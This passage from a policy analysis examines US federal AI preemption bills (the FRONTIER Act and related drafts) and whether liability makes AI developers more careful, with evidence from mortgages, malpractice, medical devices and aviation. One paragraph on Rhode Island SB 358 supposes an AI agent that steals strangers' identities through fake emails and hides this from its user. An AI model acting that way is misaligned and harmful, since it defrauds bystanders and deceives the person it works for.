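The draft's general savings clause keeps "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law." Its titles on children's online safety and chatbots expressly let states set stricter rules. Some other provisions override conflicting state laws. One of them would preempt many state claims over unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, but would replace them with a federal property right for that person and statutory damages of up to $750,000 for each work containing the copy.

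Blackburn's draft as a whole would not create a liability vacuum. The boy's parents would keep their state claims and gain federal ones, much as they would gain a federal claim under the AI LEAD Act. But the draft would leave most of the patchwork of state laws in place, which is its weakness as a model for one national rule. Barnes & Thornburg warns its clients not to assume they can retire their state compliance programs. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years and address copyright, political bias and data-center electricity costs, which gives many industries a reason to oppose it.

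### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would preserve "remedies available under the common law, including product liability claims," along with generally applicable laws and laws on how people use or deploy AI. Including generally applicable laws is important because in most states the right to sue over a relative's death comes from a statute. A clause that preserved only the common law would have given developers an argument against the families in the suicide cases.

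The draft would replace the state laws it displaced with federal rules for the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and licensed private auditors would check their work. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, but injured people could not sue under these provisions. The draft does give employees who suffer retaliation for reporting violations a right to reinstatement, double back pay and damages. Someone injured by the danger an employee had reported would have to rely on state law, which the draft keeps for that person, so it would not create a liability vacuum.

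The argument over the draft has mostly been about state regulation. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. He had a point about at least the deadlines for reporting safety incidents. New York and Illinois require developers to report them within 72 hours, while the federal draft would allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

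Bullock expected the clause to preempt much more than frontier safety laws. He predicted that courts would look at a law's effects, so a chatbot law might be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, replies that he had overlooked the word "model." The draft defines an AI model as the numbers that training produces, and "development" as what a developer does with the model before release. Most state laws concern products built on models. A company can usually comply with a chatbot law by using filters, age settings, instructions to the model and human review, without retraining the model.

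The newsletter's reading of the text is better, though Bullock's concern would be reasonable for laws that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model. The disagreement matters less for injury suits, because the draft protects common-law claims even where a verdict would push a company to retrain. It could still affect those suits indirectly, since a family that can no longer rely on a state safety statute loses an easy way to prove carelessness.

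LawAI, the research organization where Bullock works, concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step." The three-year limit offers some protection, but the federal center overseeing the system would lose its authority at the same time. Congress would have to act to keep either the preemption or most of what came with it, and it might extend both.

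### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan formally introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Trahan's office says they rewrote the preemption clause after criticism from groups including Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy organization that now supports the bill.

The Act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on the few that also spend billions of dollars on AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes safety plans, reports on new models, incident reports and outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and ignoring the order could cost $10 million per day. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that one incident will kill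 or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so the definition would not cover a chatbot that contributed to one boy's suicide.

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and reports to governments about safety incidents. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that don't target developers, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect children from harmful AI systems.

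Nearly all of the injury suits discussed so far would survive. The Raines' design claim concerns how ChatGPT treated their son, which falls outside all three areas. SB 243 would survive for the same reason, and a separate exception covers its protections for minors. AB 316 should also survive, because it governs which arguments defendants may use in court and requires no disclosure, audit or report.

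The outcome of suits over missing warnings is less certain. Suppose attackers use a model to shut down several cities' water systems, and one city argues that the developer should have warned utilities about the model's hacking abilities. The developer would call this a state-law duty to disclose information about a catastrophic risk. Section 9 covers any "other requirement," and the Supreme Court has often read "requirement" to include tort duties. OpenAI could make a similar argument in the Tumbler Ridge suits, since the families say it should have reported a dangerous user to the authorities.

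The plaintiffs would probably win this argument, because negligence is a generally applicable law and the bill exempts such laws from the whole clause. But a developer's lawyers would point out that the June draft expressly kept common-law remedies and the July bill does not mention them. Adding one sentence to the bill to preserve common-law claims would settle the matter.

Another problem is that the word "new" is ambiguous. The sponsors wrote in their summary that the clause targets existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, so they apparently meant obligations beyond the federal ones. But a judge who looked only at the text might decide that a duty already in force is not new, and let those laws stand.

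The bill also contains a small case of Nash's null preemption. Its federal duties apply only above the computing threshold, but Section 9 protects everyone who builds an AI model. If a developer trained a dangerous model below that threshold, the Act would not require it to disclose the model's catastrophic risks, and states could not impose new duties to disclose them. This gap could grow as training becomes more efficient. The summary says a new Commerce Department official could raise the threshold but mentions no power to lower it. Victims could still sue the developer for negligence, so the gap mainly affects prevention.

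In a new summary on November 19, Trahan proposed converting Section 9 to "floor preemption," Broadband Breakfast reports. State laws more protective than the federal one would then survive. A floor would remove most of the doubt about suits over missing warnings, because a jury that demanded a stronger warning would be adding protection. It would also let New York keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer.

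### Immunity for the auditors

The clearest liability vacuum in the FRONTIER Act is in a different section, which covers the licensed private organizations that check the largest developers' safety work. If a catastrophic risk from a model they assessed materialized, these auditors would be immune from all state and federal claims for the resulting losses. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by an auditor's willful misconduct. The June draft also gave auditors immunity.

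The federal claim would be very hard to win. The victim would have to prove willful misconduct, so an auditor that was merely careless would owe nothing. The proof would have to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in ordinary civil suits. An auditor that followed its obligations and the government's recommendations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. The victim could not demand documents until the auditor had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on its request. A hospital that suffered only property damage could not sue, even if the auditor had been dishonest.

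This resembles ERISA's structure, in which a narrow federal remedy excludes all state remedies. It also resembles *Corcoran*. AI developers would choose and pay their auditors, much as Bell hired United HealthCare, and might have as little reason as Bell did to look for careful ones.

Victims of an AI catastrophe could still sue the developer, however, whereas the Corcorans lost their claim against the company whose decision they blamed. The government could also revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had approved turned out to be unsafe, and the bill requires rules on conflicts of interest. Some protection may be necessary to have auditors at all, because a small firm could hardly insure itself against a $10 billion disaster, and fear of being blamed for one might keep competent firms out of the business.

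None of this explains why the immunity has to cover carelessness completely. Congress could cap what auditors owe and require them to carry insurance up to the cap. That amount might be small compared with the losses from a catastrophe, but it would matter to victims if the developer had run out of money. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from a statute that protects the makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. Congress paired that protection with a compensation program for people the products seriously injure, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. Trahan's floor for state laws would not solve this by itself, because the immunity does not depend on Section 9.

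### The Senate talks and Cantwell's framework

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own. As Stan relays the report, the bill would give developers of the most capable models a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text.

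Whether this would create a liability vacuum is unclear, partly because Congress could let only officials enforce the duty. The proposed duty concerns catastrophes, and Cruz has described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats. If the override covered all state AI laws but the duty covered only catastrophes, people with ordinary injuries would lose their protection under state AI statutes without gaining any federal protection. Their common-law claims would depend on a savings clause that nobody has published.

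Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that Law360 describes as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" risks. A plan limited to such risks would create no gap for ordinary injuries unless it also displaced the state laws that cover them. It probably would not give the boy's parents a new claim either, so the House liability draft released the same day presumably matters more to people in their position.

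### After the midterms

Democrats will control the House when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and he still wants a national standard that burdens developers as little as possible.

A ban like the 2025 moratorium now looks very unlikely. Most Democrats and some Republicans oppose it. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan's revision suggests that Democrats expect to get federal duties for frontier developers without giving up stricter state laws.

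The industry has no obvious reason to accept a federal floor, which would give companies new duties while leaving the states free to add more. Companies have usually agreed to federal regulation to escape state regulation. The July bill offered developers better terms than Trahan's revision does, yet CCIA was not among the nine organizations her office quoted in praise of the bill. If the sponsors need industry support or the president's signature, they may have to offer something else.

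Federal proposals could offer developers protection from lawsuits. A limit on liability for users' crimes, for instance, would be very valuable to developers. It would take up only a line or two in a long bill, and voters would probably notice it less than a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November, so the provisions on common-law claims and auditors could still change.

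## Whether liability makes developers more careful

If developers spend less on safety when they don't expect to pay for accidents, barring injury claims would lead to more injuries. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this, but direct evidence from AI is scarce, and studies of other industries have found mixed results.

### A model of safety spending

The standard economic model of accidents owes much to Steven Shavell, whose *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* appeared in 1987. In a simple version, a developer chooses how much to spend on safety, x, so as to minimize

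x + q · p(x) · D

Here D is the harm an accident would cause, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and q is the share of that harm the developer expects to pay for. If every victim could sue, win and collect in full, q would be 1. It is lower if some victims don't sue or cannot prove what caused their injuries, or if federal law bars their claims. ERISA's limits on damages also lower q for health insurers.

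Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm and p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars. A developer that spends nothing runs a 10% risk. The first $1 million halves the risk, and each further million reduces it by less. A developer that cares only about money will stop spending when another dollar on safety would save it less than a dollar in expected damages. With these numbers, it stops when 1 + x = 10√q.

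| What the developer expects to lose in an accident | Safety spending | Risk of an accident | Expected harm to victims | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the harm (q = 1) | $9 million | 1% | $10 million | $19 million |
| A quarter of the harm (q = 0.25) | $4 million | 2% | $20 million | $24 million |
| Nothing (q = 0) | $0 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| No damages, but $160 million in lost custom | $3 million | 2.5% | $25 million | $28 million |

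The total in the last column is lowest when the developer expects to pay for all the harm, because it then has as much reason to prevent an accident as its victims do. But most of the benefit comes from raising q from 0 to 0.25, which cuts the risk by 80%. Raising q from 0.25 to 1 only halves the remaining risk. The exact figures depend on the formula for p(x), but the first safety measures a company takes are often the cheapest and most effective. If so, even weak injury claims can reduce the risk a lot, and the many obstacles that plaintiffs face in AI cases don't show that barring their claims would be harmless.

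The last row shows why preemption would not necessarily end all care. A developer that expects to lose customers after an accident has a reason to spend $3 million even if nobody can sue. If it also expected to pay for a quarter of the harm, it would spend about $5.4 million, and the risk would be about 1.6%. Barring the claims would then raise the risk to 2.5%, a much smaller increase than the one from 2% to 10% when no customers would leave.

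How much business a developer would lose after an accident depends partly on who gets hurt. Parents who read about a chatbot and a suicide may delete the app from their children's phones. If an AI agent damages a stranger's computer system, the developer's customers may be happy with its work and have little reason to leave. Customers also have to learn what happened, and they often learn it from a lawsuit. Preemption could therefore weaken the market's response to accidents as well as removing damages.

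The calculation so far assumes strict liability. Under negligence law, the developer pays only if it was careless. If courts required every precaution that $9 million could buy, the developer would spend the $9 million and owe nothing after an accident, so it would be as careful as under strict liability. But if courts required only the well-known precautions, which cost $4 million, the developer would spend only that much. The risk of an accident would be 2%, and the victims would get nothing.

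*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok 2008) uses a version of the model in which customers can take precautions too. If the manufacturer pays for every loss, its customers have less reason to be careful. If the customers bear every loss, the manufacturer has no financial reason to be careful, at least in a model that leaves out reputation. If they share the loss, both take too little care. The right division therefore depends on who can prevent the accident more cheaply.

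### The dispute between Weil and Frazier

In June 2025, while Congress was considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, two legal scholars debated whether liability suits AI. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued against relying on it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, replied eight days later in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), arguing that developers should bear the costs of the risks they create.

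Frazier objected to using liability as the main way of regulating AI. He argued that society has not yet settled what responsible AI development looks like, and that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in ways nobody intended. But he called lawsuits like Megan Garcia's over her son's suicide "unquestionably warranted," and he credited tort law with adapting well to earlier technologies.

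Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A regulator that writes safety rules in advance has to decide how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree enormously about that. If it guesses wrong, the rules will be too strict or too lax. Liability doesn't require experts to agree. A developer that believes its model is safe can release it, and will pay little if it is right. Weil also thinks the government's lack of expertise counts in favor of liability, because developers know more than officials about how to make their systems safer, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

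This is a good answer if the rule is strict liability. Under negligence law, a juror usually still has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Fathom, an organization that works on AI governance, points out that courts set this standard only after an injury, and that non-experts set it. It sympathizes with the juror who must decide whether an AI company chose its safety tests reasonably ten years earlier. Jurors who know that an accident happened may also overestimate how predictable it was. A developer that expects verdicts to be close to random has less reason to take any particular precaution.

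Weil also doubts negligence law, but he worries that courts will ask too little of developers. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer than an SUV. He expects them to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer used established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a capable system. A developer judged this way corresponds to the one in the model that stops at $4 million.

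He helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, to deal with part of this problem. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals strangers' identities through fake emails and hides what it is doing, so that the user could not reasonably have known. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the system had intended or could have foreseen it. If the tort depends on state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had the state of mind that the court would infer from similar conduct by a person, unless the developer could rebut this.

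Frazier objects that a developer could be liable under the bill even after taking considerable care. That is true of any strict liability rule, and it is why the developer in the model considers the 1% risk that remains after it has spent $9 million. Fairness is a separate question, but the strangers whose identities the agent stole did nothing wrong either, and they could not have protected themselves by choosing another product.

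The two also disagree about how much liability would vary between states. Frazier fears that developers will face dozens of liability statutes with vague terms such as "unreasonable risk," and, like Thierer, that small companies will suffer most. Weil replies that the basic elements of negligence are very similar across the country, and that strict liability has no compliance requirements that could vary. A developer has the same incentive in every state, which is to make the system safe enough to be worth the damages it might have to pay.

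Weil is right that this makes injury suits less of a patchwork than state regulations are. He is less convincing on small companies. A startup with few users will usually cause less harm than OpenAI and so owe less in damages, but it may have to spend as much on lawyers to defend a single suit. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, shares Frazier's concern about startups and adds that special liability for AI could discourage businesses from using it even where it does better than people, such as in making unbiased hiring decisions. But Lyons would apply general laws on discrimination, fraud and negligence to humans and machines alike, so his objection is to laws like Colorado's AI Act, not to the suit by the boy's parents in the chatbot case.

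The model leaves out a cost that follows from Lyons's argument. A developer that pays for all the harm its product does, but collects only part of the benefit, may hold back a product that would do more good than harm. Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have strong incentives to invest in it even when they have to pay for the damage. Skeptics can point to technologies that developed under liability waivers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists Covid vaccines and SpaceX launches as examples. These cases show that innovation can happen under a waiver, but not that it needed one. The vaccine waiver also came with a federal compensation program.

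Unlike the developer in the model, real developers have to investigate to learn how risky their products are, and liability can make them reluctant to do so. A test that reveals a dangerous ability may protect the public if the developer fixes the problem, but the result could be damaging evidence in court if the fix fails. Negligence law partly counters this by holding companies responsible for dangers they should have discovered, but a company may sensibly fear a written warning from its own staff more than a claim that it should have looked harder. This is a serious weakness of liability for frontier AI, because developers are often the only ones who can find the risks early.

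On balance, Weil's argument that liability gives developers a useful incentive is more convincing than the case against it, but his strongest points support strict liability, which courts now apply to AI only in part. Preemption would mostly displace ordinary negligence and product defect claims, which give developers weaker incentives. Weil also accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules. He objected to the moratorium mainly because it would have removed state accountability without replacing it.

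### Companies that cannot pay and the role of insurers

A developer cannot lose more than it has. If the developer in the model has only $250 million, it expects to pay at most a quarter of a $1 billion loss, even if every victim wins. It will therefore spend $4 million on safety instead of $9 million, just as it would if the courts turned most of the victims away.

The problem gets worse as the harm grows. In the $400 billion catastrophe considered earlier, the developer has $40 billion in assets and insurance. If the same relationship between spending and risk holds, it would be worth spending $199 million on safety, which would reduce the risk to 0.05%. The developer would spend only about $62 million, leaving a risk of about 0.16%. Liability would still make the developer far more careful than it would be without liability, but the risk would be about three times the ideal level.

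Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for these risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million in damage, and the same kind of failure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster was $1 billion, so the court would add about that much to the award.

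This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that they could never pay for. But the one-in-a-thousand figure would be extremely hard to establish, and the two sides' experts might differ by a factor of a thousand. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for egregious conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards ten or more times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional. The award in this example would be a hundred times the compensatory damages. Legislation could remove the requirement of egregious conduct more easily than the constitutional limit.

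Insurance can help, depending on how insurers set premiums. If an insurer charged every developer the same premium, a fully insured developer would gain nothing from being careful, and in the model it would spend nothing on safety. If the insurer could check the developer's precautions and charge exactly the expected cost of an accident, the developer would spend the full $9 million, because each improvement would lower its premium. Its premium would then be $10 million, before the insurer's costs and profit.

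For this reason, requiring developers to carry insurance could make them more careful as well as guarantee that victims get paid. A developer with $250 million in assets would pay a premium based on the whole $1 billion risk, so it would no longer benefit from being unable to pay for all the harm. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's proposal for insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. He would use punitive damages for the risks that no insurer will cover.

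In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies that cover losses from chatbot errors. But in January 2026 new optional wording from Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, made it easier for insurers to exclude injuries connected with generative AI from general liability policies. A developer remains liable even if its policy excludes these injuries. A large company may respond to an exclusion by keeping more money in reserve and being more careful, while a small one may carry on uninsured and go bankrupt if it loses a suit.

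Insurers also have little data for pricing AI risks. They know roughly how often houses burn down, but a new AI model may behave differently from the last one. A flaw in a widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which makes the risk much harder to spread than the risk of house fires. So insurance is more likely to make developers careful about ordinary injuries, which will produce a record of claims, than about catastrophes.

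If preemption meant that nobody could sue a developer, the developer would have no reason to buy liability insurance, so no insurer would inspect its safety practices either.

### Mortgage lending after federal preemption

Mortgage lending may be the closest precedent for overriding state AI laws among the industries economists have studied. By the mid-2000s about twenty states had laws against predatory lending that went beyond federal law. Some restricted penalties for early repayment or required lenders to check that borrowers could afford their loans. In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, so researchers could compare the two groups.

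*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) examined about 1.1 million loans made between 2002 and 2006, mostly to borrowers who did not qualify for the best terms. It counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. For fixed-rate refinancing loans made before preemption, the odds of default at national banks were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in other states. For loans made afterwards, the odds were 14% lower. After adjusting for what happened at independent companies over the same period, the study estimated that preemption raised the odds of default by 20%.

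The banks' own choices also changed. Before preemption, the odds that a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan had risky features were about a third as high in states with strong laws as elsewhere. By 2005 and 2006, they were about half as high. The increase at independent companies was much smaller. These changes in loan features are better evidence about care than the default figures, because defaults also depend on things like job losses and house prices.

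The results for other loans were much weaker. Preemption had almost no estimated effect on defaults among adjustable-rate refinancing loans, and national banks' home purchase loans did no worse than those of independent companies. State laws were generally less strict about purchase loans, which may explain the second result but not the first. However, the journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), reports that the findings were most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing loans. Both versions find that preemption increased risk, but they disagree about which loans became riskier, so the 20% figure is hard to rely on.

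Di Maggio and Kermani (2015), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, studied the same preemption by comparing counties where national banks had a large share of the market before 2004 with counties where they had a small share. They then checked whether the gap changed more in states with predatory lending laws than in other states. Comparing the top and bottom tenths of counties by national banks' market share, they found that preemption increased annual lending by 11 to 15%. It reduced late payments by 30% during the boom and increased them by about as much during the recession.

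Di Maggio and Kermani suggest that easier credit first helped struggling households avoid default and later left them more fragile. Anyone judging preemption by its first two years would have concluded that it was good for borrowers. Similarly, if AI injuries did not rise soon after Congress barred state claims, that would be weak evidence about rare failures or harms that take years to appear.

The mortgage case resembles AI preemption in that a federal authority removed strict state rules and left weaker oversight, including bank examinations and nonbinding guidelines. But the evidence mainly concerns the loss of state standards of conduct, since most of these laws restricted which loans lenders could make. It therefore bears more on proposals to override statutes like California's SB 243 than on the loss of ordinary negligence suits. Many lenders also avoided much of the cost of defaults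 by selling their loans to investors. An AI developer that keeps running its own chatbot cannot pass on the risk so easily, so it might keep more of its precautions after preemption than these lenders did.

### Caps on malpractice damages

Malpractice reforms test the effect of damages more directly, because they can reduce what a patient recovers without changing the care that doctors owe. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps on noneconomic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, were associated with higher rates of preventable injuries and complications in hospitals. They studied five states that adopted caps in the early 2000s, using patient safety indicators developed by a federal health agency, according to their abstract in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*. They compared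 changes in those states with changes elsewhere, so a nationwide trend in hospital care would not by itself explain the result.

This supports the idea that liability makes people more careful, but it is not the consensus of a large literature. In an earlier draft, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2015), Black and Zabinski acknowledged that previous studies of malpractice had found "weak, often null results." A review of the research in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss new work, called the answer to whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive." Because only five states adopted caps, another change in those states at about the same time could also have affected the result.

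Liability may affect AI developers more than doctors. Malpractice insurance pays for most doctors' mistakes, and premiums often depend more on doctors' specialty and location than on their own record. Doctors also make thousands of separate decisions, many under pressure. An AI developer can protect millions of users by changing one safeguard, and its lawyers and engineers have time to discuss the change in advance. If liability improves care even in hospitals, it could plausibly make AI developers more careful too.

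The type of damages also matters. A child who dies has no lost earnings to document, so much of what a family could recover in a suit like *Raine* would be for noneconomic losses. A federal cap on those damages might therefore weaken developers' incentives to protect children more than their incentives to protect well-paid adults. Doctors usually know what good care looks like and can compare themselves with other doctors. Frazier's point about immature norms is a reason to doubt that AI developers would respond to the threat of damages as usefully as doctors do.

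### Medical devices and what lawsuits change

Medical devices are a better comparison for product design. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, with more than 215,000 cases in total. Judging by reports of deaths and injuries, the devices these companies introduced during and after the litigation were safer than their earlier ones. The companies also appeared to file more patents related to safety.

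The improvement may not be entirely due to the lawsuits. A company that sells an unusually dangerous hip implant would probably make the next one safer even if nobody sued, because surgeons would stop buying the old one. Still, this is some of the most relevant evidence for AI, because it concerns manufacturers that can redesign a product and not just individuals who can take more care.

Galasso and Luo also found that the lawsuits discouraged new products. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a company that had been sued was about 40% less likely to seek approval for new products in the same category. Its competitors in that category slowed down by roughly half as much. The decline did not spread to other kinds of devices and disappeared soon after the litigation ended, so it was narrower and briefer than the general chill on innovation that critics of product liability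 often warn about.

One likely reason for the slowdown is that plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, although states differ on when they allow this. Lawyers therefore advise companies to be cautious about changing a product during litigation. That advice would be harmful for chatbots, because a developer can change one in an afternoon, while a medical device may stay the same for years, and victims of the next failure would suffer if the developer waited. Congress or the states could limit this problem by preventing plaintiffs from using safety improvements as evidence of a defect, while still allowing the suits.

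Galasso and Luo also found that after the Supreme Court's preemption ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, litigation over devices that had passed the strictest federal review fell relative to litigation over other high-risk devices. This confirms that preemption can substantially reduce lawsuits, not only change the legal theories behind them. It does not establish that the devices became more dangerous, because the review that triggered preemption also protected patients. An AI law that barred suits without requiring comparable review would lack that protection.

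The study also examined a federal reporting program that kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of public view between 1999 and 2019. Unlike these hidden reports, public reports made litigation more likely. Victims and their lawyers cannot sue over a pattern they don't know about, so in the model, secrecy lowers q even when no law bars a claim. Federal rules that made developers publish reports of AI incidents would strengthen the incentive from the remaining state claims much more than confidential reports to a regulator would.

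### When liability drives suppliers away

A separate study of medical implants shows how liability can harm innovation. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Makers of silicone breast implants had similar trouble, and large chemical companies began refusing to sell materials for any kind of implant.

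*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign suppliers, so the shortage of materials was probably an important cause. Galasso and Luo estimated that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, although they did not subtract any benefit from avoiding dangerous ones. DuPont and the other suppliers kept innovating as before, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

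Congress responded in 1998 by exempting from liability companies that supplied materials but took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered about four to five years later. Patients could still sue the manufacturer, though a claim against a bankrupt one like Vitek would have been worth little.

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI. A frontier developer resembles DuPont in some ways, since it sells a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses, many of them small. If courts made it pay whenever a startup's therapy app hurt someone, it might stop selling to companies that make such apps. That would protect some users from bad apps but deprive others of useful ones.

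DuPont's polymer was an ordinary material, and the implant manufacturer decided how to use it. An AI developer, by contrast, trains its model to respond in particular ways and can often monitor how businesses use it. If an app gives a suicidal user dangerous advice, the developer may have been in a better position to prevent it than the startup that built the app. The implant study therefore supports protecting developers that supply a sound model to a business that misuses it, but not protecting Character Technologies or OpenAI from suits over their own chatbots.

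The implant results are unusual. Galasso and Luo describe two earlier large studies that associated greater liability with more innovation. In one, large American manufacturers that spent more on liability insurance also invested more in research. In the other, medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries. Liability can both discourage risky products and encourage safer ones, so its overall effect on innovation depends on the industry.

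### Fewer aircraft accidents with less liability

The best-known evidence against a simple link between liability and safety comes from small aircraft. Manufacturers such as Cessna, Beech and Piper had been selling planes since the late 1920s or early 1930s, and owners could sue over planes that were decades old. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft and parts that were more than 18 years old. Pilots' associations lobbied for the law because they worried that manufacturers were leaving the business, even though it took away some of their members' rights to sue.

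Helland and Tabarrok used a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 to compare aircraft on either side of the 18-year limit, before and after the law, adjusting for age and model. Losing the right to sue reduced the yearly probability of an accident by about 11%, from 0.74%. They got almost the same result when they looked only at the years after 1994, as individual planes turned 18. When they tested a made-up law dated 1987, they found no such effect, which makes it less likely that something else about 18-year-old planes was responsible. Tabarrok later wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the estimate in the published version was 13.6%.

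The explanation seems to be that pilots and owners became more careful when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. In accidents blamed only on the weather, which a pilot's precautions should have done little to prevent, crews were more likely to be wearing seat belts and to have filed a flight plan.

This does not show that manufacturers are equally careful without liability, because the planes were already at least 18 years old and their makers could no longer change the design. Helland and Tabarrok chose this case because it held manufacturers' care fixed, which let them isolate the effect on pilots. They warn against generalizing, since aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information. Their model predicts that less liability for new products would make manufacturers less careful.

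AI developers differ from aircraft manufacturers because they usually keep control of their products after releasing them. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's safeguards for every user, whereas Cessna could not redesign a plane it had sold in 1970. A hospital that could not sue its AI supplier might check the software's advice more carefully, which would be a benefit of limiting the hospital's claims. But a fourteen-year-old talking to a companion chatbot has no equivalent of a pilot's training or checklist, and the strangers whom an AI agent harms may not know it exists. The aviation evidence therefore supports limiting some claims by businesses that can take precautions, but provides little reason to limit claims by children or bystanders.

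Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. People kept flying older planes, and the paper estimates that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some people to build their own planes, which crash more often. The accident estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability, and a recession in the early 1980s would have reduced sales too.

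Aging is less of a problem for AI models, since developers replace them frequently and most users switch within months. Homebuilt planes are the more worrying comparison, because if damages made the leading chatbots expensive or very restrictive, some users would turn to models they can download and run themselves, with the safeguards removed and no solvent company to sue.

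## What a matching federal standard would have to supply

Members of Congress often present preemption as an exchange in which states give up some of their AI laws and the country gets a federal standard. Whether the exchange is fair to injured people depends on what the federal standard does for them. State tort law does five things: it sets a duty, compensates people hurt by a breach of it, gives them access to a court, brings out information through lawsuits that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, and lets injured people act on their own when officials do not.

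A federal law matches state law if it performs these five functions about as well, even by different means. A fund might pay victims faster than courts would, and inspectors might learn more than a plaintiff's lawyers. The federal law also shouldn't have to do more than state law actually does. In the $400 billion catastrophe described earlier, victims would collect ten cents on the dollar under state law, so a federal fund that paid twenty would be an improvement.

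The table applies the test to six candidates.

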